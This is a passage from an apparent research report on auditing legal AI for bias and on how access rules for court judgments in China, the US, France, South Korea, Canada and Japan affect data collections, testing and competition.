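- Imbalanced inaccuracy means that the model's sentences are further from the real ones for one group than for another.

A model can be biased even if it is equally accurate for each group. If the real sentence for both a man and a woman is 150 months, and the model gives the man 100 months and the woman 200, it favors the man but is off by 50 months in both cases.

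To test for bias, the researchers compared versions of the same judgment, so that differences between cases could not affect the result. They made 96 comparisons for each model. At the usual 5% threshold, about 5 of these would look significant by chance, so they called a model biased only if it had more significant results than chance would plausibly produce. This calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but they all draw on the same pool of judgments, so it may overstate the certainty somewhat.

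Fourteen of the 15 models in the main test were biased by this standard, and 14 showed imbalanced inaccuracy. On average, changing a detail changed the sentence in more than 15% of the judgments. Some of these changes are probably random, since language models can give different answers to identical questions even at their most predictable setting.

Personal characteristics produced more bias than other details. Where a defendant's sex or household registration had a significant effect, women generally received shorter sentences and people registered in rural areas tended to receive longer ones. Earlier studies had found the same patterns among human judges. But the models also reacted to details that Chinese judgments rarely mention, such as sexual orientation, so court records can't be the only source of the bias.

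More accurate models tended to be more biased, perhaps because they had learned the courts' sentencing habits more thoroughly. Newer models in the sample were no fairer than older ones. None of the models was accurate enough for real sentencing, since the average error was about 65 months. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

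Selective publication affects the three measures differently. It can't create a false difference between two versions of the same case, but it can change the average gap across cases. Suppose a model adds five months to one group's sentences in assault cases and treats the groups equally in all others. If assaults make up 40% of the test cases but 10% of the court's caseload, the test shows an average gap of two months, but the average gap across the caseload is half a month. Imbalanced inaccuracy is more vulnerable because it also relies on the real sentences in published judgments. The study's main text does not discuss selective publication.

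Changing one detail of a case also misses unfairness that comes from other differences between real cases. Suppose an AI research assistant gives worse answers to people without lawyers because those people leave out important facts. An auditor who changes "has a lawyer" to "has no lawyer" but keeps the facts the same will find no difference. Similarly, changing a stated ethnicity but not the person's name, job and home town may not trigger a bias that depends on those clues.

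The method is hard to use on products that forbid automated queries, as LexisNexis does. At one minute per question, entering 177,100 versions by hand would take almost 3,000 hours. An outsider would have to limit the test to a few details in a few hundred cases, which could reveal a large bias but probably not a small one.

### Joining partial records

American federal courts publish a great deal of sentencing data, but they don't publish the defendant's race, the sentence and the judge together in one source. *JUSTFAIR* (Ciocanel, Topaz and colleagues, 2020) joins several sources into a free database that shows all three.

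The US Sentencing Commission publishes the defendant's characteristics, the crime and the sentence, but not the judge or the docket number. The Federal Judicial Center publishes docket numbers and sentences. The researchers matched records in the two datasets that had the same district, month, year, prison term, fine and probation term. They kept a match only if it was unique and the two records shared at least one legal provision. They then looked up each docket number on PACER, where the case title often ends with the judge's initials, such as "DBH" for David Brock Hornby in the District of Maine, and used lists of judges to find the full names.

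| Stage | Records left | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| Sentencing Commission data, 2001–2018 | 1,265,688 | 100% |
| Matched to a docket number | 860,220 | 68% |
| Matched to a judge's initials | 809,405 | 64% |
| Matched to a named judge who was in office at the time | 595,850 | 47% |

The researchers checked the judges' names in JUSTFAIR against 400 random court opinions. The database included 157 of these cases and had the right judge in 154 (98%). In the other three, a different judge had taken over after sentencing.

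That check measures whether the names are right, but not whether the 47% resemble the other cases. When two people in the same district and month each receive 60 months with no fine or probation, their records can't be told apart, so the database leaves both out. Common sentences in busy courts are therefore the most likely to be missing. Seven districts are missing completely, mostly because PACER does not give judges' initials there. They include the Northern District of Illinois, which covers Chicago, and the Southern District of Texas, which covers Houston and part of the Mexican border. An auditor could not use JUSTFAIR to study immigration crimes in southern Texas.

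The match also undoes some of the privacy protection in the original data, because anyone with a docket number can look up the defendant's name on PACER and attach it to the personal details in the Sentencing Commission's file. An attacker would use the same technique on a pseudonymised judgment.

Such a database can give an auditor of legal AI the missing data on group membership. She could run a sentence predictor on federal cases, look up each defendant's race by docket number, and calculate the gaps between racial groups. She would still need documents from before sentencing as input for the predictor.

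### From average gaps to individual judges

In 2021 several of the same researchers used JUSTFAIR to rank federal judges by how much longer their sentences were for Black and Hispanic defendants than for white ones. They soon withdrew the results for individual judges. The revised paper asked readers not to rely on the earlier version, according to *“The most discriminatory federal judges” update* (2021). *Authors of provocative paper retract judge-specific claims* (2021) quotes the lead author, Christian Michael Smith, explaining that a judge who had done nothing wrong could have ended up at the extreme end of the ranking because of chance, missing data or hidden differences between cases.

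Chance alone can make a fair judge look biased. Suppose 1,000 judges are all perfectly fair, and the estimate of each judge's racial gap in sentence length has a standard error of 15 percentage points. The highest of the 1,000 estimates is typically about 3.2 standard errors above zero, so that judge would appear to give one group sentences almost 50% longer than the other's.

The published version, *Racial Disparities in Criminal Sentencing Vary Considerably across Federal Judges* (Goldrosen, Smith and colleagues, 2023), kept the conclusions that the data could support. It analysed 380,000 sentences from 2006 to 2019 and found that, after adjusting for case characteristics, white defendants' sentences were on average 13% shorter than Black defendants' and 19% shorter than Hispanic defendants'. The gaps varied considerably from judge to judge. An auditor can show that judges differ without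 being able to reliably identify which ones are biased.

Comparing groups of judges is also safer, because each group has many more cases. Cohen and Yang (2019), in *Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions*, linked more than 500,000 federal defendants to their judges. The sentencing gap between Black and similar non-Black defendants was three months wider under judges appointed by Republican presidents than under those appointed by Democrats. The preprint *Presidential Appointments, Sentencing Discretion, and Ethnoracial Disparities in U.S. Federal Courts* extends this work to more than 137,000 sentences from 2018 to 2023. Its main finding is that judges appointed by Donald Trump were the least likely to show leniency to defendants of any ethnic group.

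Like researchers who study appeals panels, Cohen and Yang relied on random assignment, which gives each judge a similar mix of cases. TRAC, which obtains sentencing data through freedom of information requests, compares judges within the same courthouse for this reason.

Judges in the same court receive similar cases when the court assigns them at random, but incomplete records can undo this similarity. Suppose one of two judges often gives round-number sentences that JUSTFAIR can't match. The cases that remain for the two judges are no longer similar.

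### The French ban on profiling judges

Since March 2019, French law has prohibited anyone from reusing the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalties are five years in prison and a €300,000 fine, according to *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025). A ranking like the one the JUSTFAIR researchers withdrew would be a crime in France, even if its data were perfect.

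Zambrano wanted to know whether child custody outcomes in the French appeal courts depend on the judge. To comply with the law, he processed the judges' names separately from the outcomes and replaced each name with a seven-letter word from the dictionary. His data contains 18,937 rulings, one for each child, from 10,306 cases.

He then trained a separate model for each of the 13 judges with more than 300 rulings, and a general model on 11,975 rulings by all the other judges. A language model, Llama 3.3, extracted the facts from each judgment, such as what each parent had asked for, and simpler software predicted whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both. The best single-judge models reached an F1 of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the general model, despite having far less training data. The single-judge models did not work well on other judges' cases.

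Zambrano concludes that the judge's identity plays a measurable part in the outcome. The result fits that conclusion, but several other explanations are possible:

- **Siblings:** The 13 judges' cases involved an average of 1.8 children. If one sibling's ruling was in the training data and another's was in the test data, a model could score well by recognising the family. It would lose this advantage on other judges' cases.
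- **Location:** Most of the judges sat in one court, so a model may have learned local patterns. Shared custody made up 20% of rulings in Pau and 5% in Montpellier.
- **Writing style:** The facts came from finished judgments. A model may have learned how a judge describes a parent who is about to lose, not how the judge decides.
- **Small tests:** Zambrano kept 20% of each judge's rulings for testing, which left only about 62 for the judge with the fewest. A score on so few rulings could be several points too high or too low.

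Comparing judges in the same city removes some of the effect of location. In Lyon, the judge called "Gargote" placed children with their mothers in 75% of rulings and the judge called "Orillon" in 65%. But the two judges mostly worked in different years, and their cases may have differed.

Zambrano acknowledges that the database had gaps in some judges' records, but he found unbroken sequences of decisions for most judges and thinks the missing cases are unlikely to have biased the results.

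The pseudonyms also protect the judges poorly, because the paper lists each judge's city, first and last year, and number of cases. Someone with access to the same database could probably find out which presiding judge in Nancy decided 457 custody cases between 2007 and 2015. Leaving out those details would protect the judges better, but readers could no longer check whether location explains the results.

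The ban need not stop an auditor from testing whether an AI system treats mothers and fathers differently, since this test doesn't require judges' names. But the ban does make it risky to investigate whether the system has copied the habits of a few judges. Such copying is a concern with the French custody data, in which 13 judges account for 37% of the rulings.

### Hidden judges' names in China

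Some local courts in China have blacked out judges' names and case numbers since about 2023. In January 2026, the Supreme People's Court ordered them to stop.

The judges' names would let an auditor check whether a few judges wrote most of the judgments in a model's training or test data, and compare the model's errors across judges. The case numbers matter just as much because they let researchers link a judgment to other records, as docket numbers did for JUSTFAIR. If courts don't restore these details in older judgments, auditors will lack them for about three years of judgments.

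Even with every name visible, comparing Chinese judges would be less reliable than comparing American judges. Chinese courts published only part of their caseload, so two judges could appear to differ because their courts withheld different cases.

### Choosing a design

| Design | What it needs | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy group totals | An organisation willing to release honest counts | How large a gap is | Why the gap exists |
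| Individual records with the system's outputs | Each person's group and outcome, and several hundred records per group | How large a gap is, and in which kinds of case | Whether the gap is the same in missing cases |
| Changing one detail | Permission to run the system many times, and realistic cases | That the detail affects the output | How many real people it affects |
| Linked records | Public sources that share enough details to match | Average gaps in real decisions, and variation between judges | That a particular judge is biased |
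| A model for each judge | Hundreds of rulings per judge, and a lawful way to tell judges apart | That outcomes are easier to predict when the judge is known | That the judge, and not the local mix of cases, is the cause |

It is usually best for an outside auditor to start by changing one detail of a case and comparing the system's answers, because this requires no cooperation from the court. If the answers change with the defendant's sex or ethnicity, the auditor has found a problem, however selective the published cases are. If they don't, the system could still be failing people whose cases are harder or less well documented. Checking for that requires real outcomes by group, which a court can provide most cheaply by publishing totals with a little noise added.

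## Whether restricted access favours proprietary datasets

An auditor who can't get enough judgments from the courts might turn to a company that has collected them itself. Advocates of open records argue that restricted access is what gives such companies their power. Their argument has three steps:

- Restricted records make it expensive to collect judgments.
- The expense favours whoever already has a collection.
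- Outsiders can't check a private collection or the software that depends on it.

Even if judgments are expensive, several rival companies might be able to afford them. A company that owns the only large collection might still let outsiders test it. The owner can also be a court, as in China and South Korea.

### The price of a collection in South Korea

LBox and its competitor Bigcase sell access to Korean judgments and AI tools that search them. Lee reports in the MLex article that such companies advertise up to 4 million decisions, which they often had to request and buy by hand. At 1,000 won each, 4 million decisions would cost 4 billion won, or about $2.4 million, in fees alone. Stanford's directory of legal technology companies lists LBox's total funding as $14 million (CodeX's *LBox*), so buying that many decisions would have used about a sixth of that funding.

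The actual fees may be lower because some decisions are free on the courts' website, but staff time would add to the cost. If requesting, downloading and filing one judgment took five minutes, 4 million judgments would take about 333,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 200 people. A company with investors can pay for this over several years, but a university research group probably can't.

Most of the people who complain about the cost of collecting decisions would gain from lower fees. Rachel Boram Won, an executive at the legal technology company Bhsn, told MLex that the company must buy decisions or copy them by hand, which is a considerable burden. Hong Dae-sik, a law professor at Sogang University and former judge who does not work for any of the companies, said that access to data is critical and that Korea risks falling behind. His comment is about the whole industry and does not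 address which companies benefit. The fee is public, so the claim that collecting decisions is expensive can be checked without relying on anyone's statements.

Companies cannot buy some judgments because parties can ask a court to restrict access to a whole decision. Lee reports that this happens frequently in antitrust appeals and other cases involving foreign companies. A company could therefore buy every judgment for sale and still have almost nothing on some areas of competition law. Lawyers often obtain earlier rulings through unofficial networks, which would help an established firm more than a new one.

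### Whether the expense protects established companies

A company pays the same fee for a judgment however many subscribers it has. Buying 250,000 new judgments a year, about the number of criminal judgments the courts' paid service released annually before 2020, would cost 250 million won. An established company with 10,000 subscribers would need 25,000 won from each to cover this, while a newcomer with 500 would need 500,000 won. The newcomer would also have to buy older judgments before it could offer a comparable search.

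Won described the number of rulings on a platform as a competitive advantage. The market also shows some sign of consolidation. Song's *LegalTech Firms Backed by VC Investment Expand Their Reach Through Acquisitions* (2026) reports that LBox (spelled "Elbox" in the article) bought CaseNote, a rival case-law service, and doubled its revenue.

The purchase fits the argument but doesn't prove it. Part of the added revenue may be CaseNote's own. Two collections drawn largely from the courts' paid service would also overlap heavily, so LBox may have wanted CaseNote's customers more than its judgments. Song describes the deal as part of a wider run of acquisitions by venture-funded legal technology companies, which could have happened even if judgments had been free.

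Lobbying by legal AI companies is evidence against the idea that closed records mainly protect them. Korean legal AI start-ups are pressing parliament and the government to release more judgments. BizHankook's *Judgments are Money* reports that start-ups want full public disclosure, while the Korean Bar Association wants access limited to lawyers at first. If a large collection were a company's main defence against newcomers, it would have good reason not to lobby for disclosure. Perhaps the companies expect to save more in fees than they would lose to new competitors, or to improve their products with fuller texts. Smaller companies would also gain more than larger ones, and the reports don't show whether LBox and Bhsn are equally keen on disclosure.

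China is a clearer case of an advantage that newcomers can't buy. After courts removed hundreds of thousands of criminal judgments from China Judgments Online, anyone who had already downloaded them had data that new developers could no longer get from the site. The copy of 42 million cases used by Liebman, Stern and colleagues belongs to academic researchers, but a company with a similar copy would have the same advantage. A newcomer in South Korea can still catch up by spending money, whereas one in China would have to find someone willing to share an old copy.

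### Checking a private collection

The advertised figure of 4 million decisions is hard to reconcile with official figures. *K-LegalDeID* puts the number of judgments with names removed at about 1.6 million, based on material from 2019. The courts have released more since, which could explain the whole difference. The companies might also count other kinds of document, or judgments they obtained from lawyers.

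A subscriber could estimate what share of judgments a private collection covers. She could choose 400 judgments at random from the courts' own search service and look up each one in the company's product. If she found 240, she would estimate coverage at 60%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The estimate would not include judgments that the courts withhold, but buyers could use it to compare products.

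In August 2025 Law&Company began offering its Bigcase service and the AI assistant Super Lawyer free to students and professors at 25 law schools, according to Financial News' *Law&Company, Free AI Legal Services for Law School Students and Professors* (2025). If the terms of use allow it, they could test both products by entering questions and marking the answers, as Magesh and colleagues did with American products.

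The fee is a much smaller obstacle to checking a product than to building one. Suppose a tester asks 200 questions and each answer cites five decisions. By buying those 1,000 decisions, the tester could check whether each one exists and supports the point it is cited for. This would cost 1 million won, or about $600, while buying 4 million decisions would cost 4,000 times as much.

Finding out what the product missed is harder because it takes another large collection, which probably belongs to a competitor. LBox's free dataset of 147,000 precedents would be less than 4% of a collection of 4 million. LBox chose which part to release, so outsiders can't use the sample to judge how good the rest is.

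### Courts that build their own AI systems

The Supreme People's Court of China introduced a language model called Faxin in November 2024. Its publishing house, the People's Court Press, manages the project. The press's editor-in-chief said that the platform had gathered 320 million pieces of legal information, including rulings, other cases and legal opinions, according to China Daily's *China launches artificial intelligence platform to boost judicial efficiency* (2024). Sprick, in *AI for China's Courts*, lists four sources for its training data:

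| Source | Contents | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| China Judgments Online | Almost 160 million decisions | The public |
| People's Court case database | Selected and edited cases | The public |
| Faxin legal database | Laws, cases and academic writing | Users of the press's service |
| Legal Answers Net | Guidance on applying the law | Court staff |

If the 320 million items include all of China Judgments Online, that site supplied about half of them. An outside developer could therefore have collected much of the same material, at least before the deletions and the fall in uploads. But an outsider cannot obtain the guidance written for court staff or see whether it changes the model's answers.

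Ma reports in *China to cut back access to court rulings* that police can also use the courts' internal database of judgments, and that the top court justified publishing less partly by saying the mass of online data posed a security threat. Sprick does not list this database among Faxin's sources. If the court added it to them, the model would have access to recent administrative judgments that have almost disappeared from the public site.

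According to Sprick, it is unclear how the court tested Faxin. LawBench, a public benchmark for Chinese legal AI, has no result for it. The models tested on LawBench did well at predicting criminal sentences and calculating criminal damages, but much worse at citing or applying specific articles of law. Outsiders can't tell whether Faxin has the same weakness. The press promises in its marketing that the model upholds "a correct political orientation", which concerns what the model will say rather than its legal accuracy.

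To avoid benchmark contamination, an outsider would have to test Faxin on judgments issued after its training ended. China Judgments Online still publishes enough of these for common types of case, so the main obstacle is access to the model. Officials at the press have said that Faxin will eventually serve the public, which would let outsiders query it.

South Korea's Supreme Court began piloting an AI system for judges and court staff on 13 February 2026. It answers questions by finding and summarising relevant material, and shows the precedents or statutes it relied on. The court built the system on its own internal platform, without commercial language models. The system's training data includes judgments from lower courts, practical manuals and legal commentaries, according to Choi (2026), in *"AI to Assist Judges"... Court Pilots AI Trial Support System*.

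The only testing Choi describes is user feedback during the trial, along with a rule that users must check the answers themselves. The court gave no accuracy figures when it announced the system. Feedback will catch some errors, since a judge who opens a cited precedent can see whether it supports the point. But judges will rarely notice when the system has missed a relevant judgment. If it finds only seven of the ten judgments that bear on a question, the judge will probably still report that the answer was good.

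The court could measure this better than anyone else. It could take 100 questions from real cases, have experienced researchers find the relevant judgments by hand, and count how many of them the system finds. An outsider would struggle to repeat the test because she couldn't use the system and would have to buy the lower-court judgments, which would come with the names removed.

These two systems show that restricted records prevent outside checks, but they are weak evidence that the restrictions give courts their advantage. A court has its own files however much it publishes, and courts in countries with open records can build AI systems too. With open records, however, others could build a rival system from the same judgments and compare their performance.

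### Bulk access in Canada

Canada's law societies set up the non-profit Canadian Legal Information Institute (CanLII) in 2001. It has more than 3 million documents and is the only free online source of decisions for many courts and tribunals. Anyone can read the documents one at a time, but CanLII's terms of use forbid bulk or automated downloads. In *Introducing the A2AJ's Canadian Legal Data*, Wallace and Rehaag (2025) argue that this makes CanLII a barrier to the access it was meant to provide. They have a stake in the argument because they run a free alternative to CanLII.

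The best evidence critics of restricted access have that it deters newcomers is what CanLII told a parliamentary committee in 2018. It said it knew of several Canadian start-ups that had abandoned legal products because they couldn't get data. CanLII had no obvious reason to exaggerate a problem that its own terms contributed to.

Lexum, which built CanLII's website, used CanLII's documents to develop machine learning tools and in 2018 invited courts, publishers and others to try them. CanLII bought Lexum that year in a deal that Wallace and Rehaag estimate at $4 million. One tool, introduced in 2019, predicts which legal authorities are relevant to a set of facts. A start-up could not have trained a competing tool on the same documents without CanLII's permission.

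In Quebec, a court ruling in favour of open access had a limited effect. During the 1990s the public legal publisher SOQUIJ released only about 20% of the decisions of Quebec courts. A commercial publisher, Wilson & Lafleur, sued for the rest, and in 2000 the Quebec Court of Appeal ruled that it, like everyone, had a right to the full text of all decisions. The province then required SOQUIJ to put decisions online for free. But when Wallace and Rehaag's project asked for bulk access, SOQUIJ refused, saying that only CanLII, Westlaw, Quicklaw and a legal information centre called CAIJ could have it. Quicklaw belongs to LexisNexis, so the two largest commercial publishers have the bulk access that a university project was refused.

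CanLII has reasons for its caution. It said in 2021 that it had never believed it had clear permission to redistribute decisions or to decide who should get them in bulk. The courts had also attached conditions to the decisions they supplied. In 2014 a Romanian website copied judgments from CanLII, let search engines index them, and charged embarrassed litigants to remove them. Wallace and Rehaag answer that many Canadian courts already let skilled users download everything on their websites, and that the Canadian Judicial Council has published guidelines for handling bulk requests.

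In November 2024 CanLII sued Caseway, a Vancouver start-up with a legal chatbot, alleging that it had downloaded more than 3.5 million records in breach of CanLII's terms and copyright (Singh, 2024, *CanLII sues AI-based legal research platform for alleged data scraping*). The parties settled in March 2026 on confidential terms (So, 2026, *CanLII settles copyright infringement suit with AI legal assistant Caseway AI*). Caseway said in a press release that the outcome marked a shift away from "attempting to slow technological progress through litigation", but BetaKit's *Online legal database CanLII and AI startup Caseway settle copyright dispute* also quotes a joint statement in which the parties said only that each would move forward independently.

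Because the case settled, no court decided whether CanLII can use copyright or its terms to stop a competitor. The settlement also left unresolved where Caseway got its content, which affects how much the restrictions matter. According to Stephens in *Copyright, AI and the Legal Profession (Who Blinked?)*, Caseway's defence was that it took its content from other public sources and never used CanLII's. If that was true, a small company could build a useful collection without CanLII, but if CanLII was right, Caseway needed CanLII's collection badly enough to risk a lawsuit.

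Wallace and Rehaag's own dataset suggests that doing without CanLII is difficult. They follow its terms and collect decisions from courts' websites or directly from tribunals. By September 2025 they had 116,734 decisions, about 85% of them from federal courts and tribunals. The only provincial court included was the Ontario Court of Appeal. Some courts and tribunals, such as Ontario's Landlord and Tenant Board, don't publish decisions on their websites, and the dataset has none of theirs. The dataset is free to inspect and copy, but it would give a tester many refugee cases and no eviction cases.

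### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Ross Intelligence built an AI search engine for American law. A user typed a question in plain language, and the system returned relevant passages from court opinions without writing answers of its own. Ross already had about 10 million opinions, which are free of copyright, according to the appeal court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026).

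Ross lacked examples of questions matched with good and bad answers. Westlaw's headnotes are close to this. They are short statements of points of law that its editors write and link to the passages they summarise. Ross asked for a licence to Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then paid the company LegalEase for about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant.

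The writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. If a headnote said that a landlord who knows of a broken stair must warn visitors, the memo would ask whether such a landlord must warn them. The "great" answer was usually the passage that Westlaw had linked to that headnote, so both the question and the answer came from the editors' work.

Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. Ross shut down its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the litigation, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, left most of the issues for a jury, but he changed his mind in February 2025. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH and West Publishing Corp. v. ROSS Intelligence*, Bibas (2025) compared each of 2,830 headnotes with the memos and the opinions, and found that Ross had infringed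 copyright in 2,243.

Ross argued that its copying was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that permits some copying without a licence. Bibas weighed the four factors that the law sets out:

| Factor | In favour of | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the copying | Thomson Reuters | Ross used the headnotes commercially, to build a competing research tool |
| Nature of the original | Ross | Headnotes take some creativity, but less than a novel |
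| Amount used | Ross | Users never saw the headnotes |
| Effect on the market | Thomson Reuters | Ross meant to replace Westlaw, and the copying could harm a potential market for AI training data |

Bibas gave the most weight to the effect on the market and ruled against Ross. The Third Circuit upheld the decision on 29 September 2026, becoming the first American appeals court to rule on whether training AI on copyrighted material is fair use, though the case did not involve generative AI. Montgomery-Reeves called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Outsiders still can't fully check the comparison between the headnotes and the memo questions, because the court record of both is sealed. The example in Bibas's opinion is invented.

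Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the ruling's treatment of fair use and of merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Thomson Reuters tells its editors to generally follow the court's own language, so there may be few other ways to word some headnotes, but Bibas thought there were many ways to state a point of law. In the *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief AS FILED* (2025), a group of innovators told the appeals court that overly broad copyright claims should not let owners monopolise markets. People who build AI tools would benefit from weaker copyright, and Bibas had already found that Ross failed to show that Thomson Reuters misused its copyrights to stifle competition.

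The refusal to license is good evidence that an established company will use its collection to keep out a rival. But the company withheld its editors' work, not the opinions, which Ross already had, so more open court records would not have solved Ross's problem.

Bibas thought that Ross could have created the same training data without copying. The extra work seems manageable. If writing a question from the opinion took 20 minutes longer than adapting a headnote, 25,000 memos would take about 8,300 extra hours, or a year's work for five people. Language models can now draft questions from opinions too, so such data is probably less scarce than when Ross needed it.

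### Proprietary datasets where judgments are open

Lee contrasts South Korea with countries that have open court data, where legal AI services compete on technology and not on how much data they have hoarded. The Ross case shows that this contrast is too sharp, because American companies also compete over data, though more over what they have added to the judgments. According to BetaKit, the Canadian legal software company Clio sued its competitor Alexi in December over a database central to Clio's AI products.

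Proprietary collections also arose long before AI. In the late 1960s Queen's University in Ontario began a project to make law searchable by computer, and employed more than 60 people to type in cases, statutes and books. Wallace and Rehaag describe how the project lost its support from IBM and then from the government. Two professors agreed to buy it for $130,000 and turned it into a company, later called Quicklaw, which licensed its search technology to West, the publisher behind Westlaw. The collection became proprietary because it was expensive to create and public funding had ended, not because courts kept judgments secret.

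The collections in the four countries are all hard to copy in full, but they differ in what a rival or a tester can do:

| Collection | Can a rival gather the same decisions? | Can an outsider check a cited decision? |
|---|---|---|
| LBox and Bigcase, South Korea | Mostly, at 1,000 won each | Yes, at the same price, unless access is restricted |
| Faxin, China | Only what is still on public websites | Only if it is still online |
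| CanLII, Canada | Only from courts that publish elsewhere or agree to supply them | Yes, free |
| Westlaw, United States | Mostly, but not the headnotes | Yes, for most opinions |

Restricted access seems to affect whether anyone can check the products built on proprietary datasets more than whether those datasets exist. Magesh and colleagues checked Westlaw's tool by opening the decisions it cited.

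### Comparisons that could show cause

These case reports show that restrictions raise the cost of collecting judgments, but not that they cause a few companies to dominate. South Korea has restricted records and large private collections, while the United States has much more open records and even larger private collections. Because the two countries also differ in population, investment and the age of their publishers, comparing them can't show how many competitors South Korea would have if its judgments were free.

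Canada allows a fairer comparison within one country because access varies by court. Federal immigration decisions are available in bulk, while Ontario's tenancy decisions mostly aren't. Both areas involve many people with low incomes. A researcher could count the independent AI tools for each, record their prices, and note whether outsiders have tested them. Wallace and Rehaag show that open data makes such tools easy to build. With a few lines of code, they had software read a week's immigration decisions from the Federal Court and write a memo on the errors the court had found. But immigration tools have a larger market, because immigration law is the same across most of the country and tenancy law is not. The researcher would need several such pairs of courts to separate the effect of access from that of market size.

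A change in the access rules would be more informative, especially if it applied to only some judgments. Suppose South Korea made civil judgments free to download in bulk but kept charging for criminal ones. Three years later, the number of independent tools has risen from 4 to 12 for civil law and from 4 to 7 for criminal law. Civil law gained 8 tools, but criminal law gained 3 without any change in access, so a better estimate of the new rule's effect is 5. This assumes that the two areas would otherwise have grown at the same pace. The estimate would be too low if companies drawn in by the free civil judgments also built criminal tools.

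The researcher would also have to check who asked for the rule, because private companies sometimes cause the restrictions. In the 1970s English-language publishers in Canada refused to share their databases with a planned public search service, and the project failed. Three publishers sued Ontario's law society in 1993 for photocopying legal materials for library users, and lost in 2004. If established companies persuade a court to keep its records closed, their dominance is at least as much a cause of the restriction as a result of it. Korean companies are lobbying for more access, so this problem is less likely there. To use any reform there as a test, a researcher would have to record the number, prices and coverage of products before the rules change.

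## Laws and licences that open court records under conditions

Japanese courts issue about 200,000 civil judgments a year, but only a few per cent reach publishers and databases, according to the Ministry of Justice's *民事判決情報データベース化検討会報告書の概要* (2024), a summary of an expert panel's report. Under a law that parliament passed in May 2025, one organisation will collect nearly all new civil judgments, pseudonymise them and sell them as a single database.

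### What Japan's Act covers

Japan's *Act to Promote the Utilization of Electronic Civil Court Information* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025) covers electronic judgments in civil and administrative cases, and other written rulings that the Ministry of Justice considers useful for interpreting the law. It excludes criminal judgments and older paper judgments. The country's civil courts switched to electronic filing and judgments in May 2026 (Ito, 2026, *2027年からすべての民事判決がデータベース化､判例検索会社は弁護士が使いやすい新たなサービスを模索*), so the database will at first contain only recent judgments.

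The Supreme Court will supply the judgments to a non-profit "designated corporation", leaving out passages that a court has closed to inspection. The corporation must process each text so that a reader can't identify a specific person without comparing it with other information. It has to delete or replace names, dates of birth and similar details, and the replacements can't follow a reversible pattern, such as a fixed code that always turns "Tanaka" into the same letters. Judges' names can stay, and the ministry can exempt other people whose interests are unlikely to suffer.

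The corporation must sign a contract with anyone who applies, unless the applicant has lied or the corporation has another justifiable ground that the ministry recognises. In answers drafted for parliament, the Ministry of Justice (2025) named database publishers, legal technology companies and research institutions as likely buyers. Individuals may apply too, but the ministry expects buyers to take the whole database, because a system for supplying single judgments would be expensive and push up the fees. The ministry also plans to let the corporation refuse forms of supply that it can't easily handle.

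Users' duties will come mostly from these contracts. The Act prohibits the corporation from trying to identify people in the pseudonymised texts, but this ban doesn't cover users. The criminal penalties for leaking personal details also apply only to the corporation's staff and contractors. In its basic policy of January 2026, the ministry tells the corporation to forbid improper use in its contracts, and the expert panel wanted the corporation to stop supplying anyone who misuses the data.

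### Fees and start date

User fees must pay for the whole operation, according to the ministry's call for applications, *民事裁判情報管理提供機関の指定公募要領* (2026). Under the basic policy, fees should be reasonable in relation to costs and not too heavy for users. The corporation will have no competitors. The ministry argued that several suppliers would duplicate the work, raise the risk of leaks and complicate corrections, and that the justice minister's approval of the fees will prevent overcharging.

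The amount each user pays could depend heavily on how many sign up. If the database cost ¥600 million a year to run, 30 users would each pay ¥20 million, while 150 users would each pay ¥4 million. A university group could perhaps afford the lower fee but probably not the higher one.

South Korea charges per judgment, so a tester who needs 1,000 pays 1 million won, while a company that wants millions pays billions. Japan sells a year's judgments for a single fee, which suits the company, but a tester who needs 1,000 has to buy all 200,000. The tester could instead subscribe to a private database built from the same texts, and the ministry notes that some existing ones cost about ¥10,000 a month.

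Part of the Act took effect on 15 January 2026, and the ministry accepted applications to run the database from 27 January to 5 March. The remaining provisions, including those on the Supreme Court's supply of judgments, must take effect by the end of May 2027. Ito reported in October 2026 that the service could begin as early as that month.

### What a tester could do with the Japanese database

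| What a test or audit needs | Would the database supply it? |
|---|---|
| Cases that resemble the courts' civil caseload | Yes, for cases that end in a judgment |
| Correct outcomes | Yes, with some information on appeals |
| Documents from before the judgment | No |
| Original texts for testing name-removal software | No |
| Each party's sex, nationality or ethnicity | Only if the judgment mentions it and the corporation leaves it in |
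| The judge's name | Yes |

The biggest gain is in coverage. Japan's courts have so far chosen which judgments to publish for their value as references. Okubo and Ishida (2025), a Tokyo judge and a ministry official, write in *民事裁判情報の活用の促進に関する法律の概要と実務への影響* that the new system will include cases of no particular interest as precedents. When only 3% of judgments are visible, a system's accuracy across all judgments can only be narrowed to a range 97 percentage points wide, but that range almost disappears when nearly all judgments are available. The database would still omit settled cases, so a predictor could do well on it and mislead a client whose dispute is likely to settle.

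Under the basic policy, the texts should also be machine-readable, and the ministry lists statistical analysis and AI development among the expected uses. New judgments would help testers avoid benchmark contamination. But developers can buy the same database, so each batch would stay uncontaminated only until the next round of training.

An outcome predictor would still be hard to test fairly, because the database will include the judge's account of the facts, which can contain clues to the result, but will leave out the claim and the evidence.

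A bias audit would benefit mainly from the judges' names. With nearly complete records, an auditor could check whether a few judges wrote most of a model's training data, and compare judges without worrying that their courts had withheld different cases. A ranking could still make a fair judge look biased by chance. Comparing groups of litigants would be harder, because the corporation will remove the names that an auditor might use to guess ethnicity. A court that wants this comparison would have to release totals by group itself.

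The Act also makes it difficult to use simulated attacks to measure the risk of re-identification. The corporation will hold both versions of each judgment, so it could check the attackers' guesses, but the ban on identifying people, read literally, would stop it from running the experiment unless another law allowed it. Outsiders might be free to try, depending on their contracts, but they couldn't check most of their guesses.

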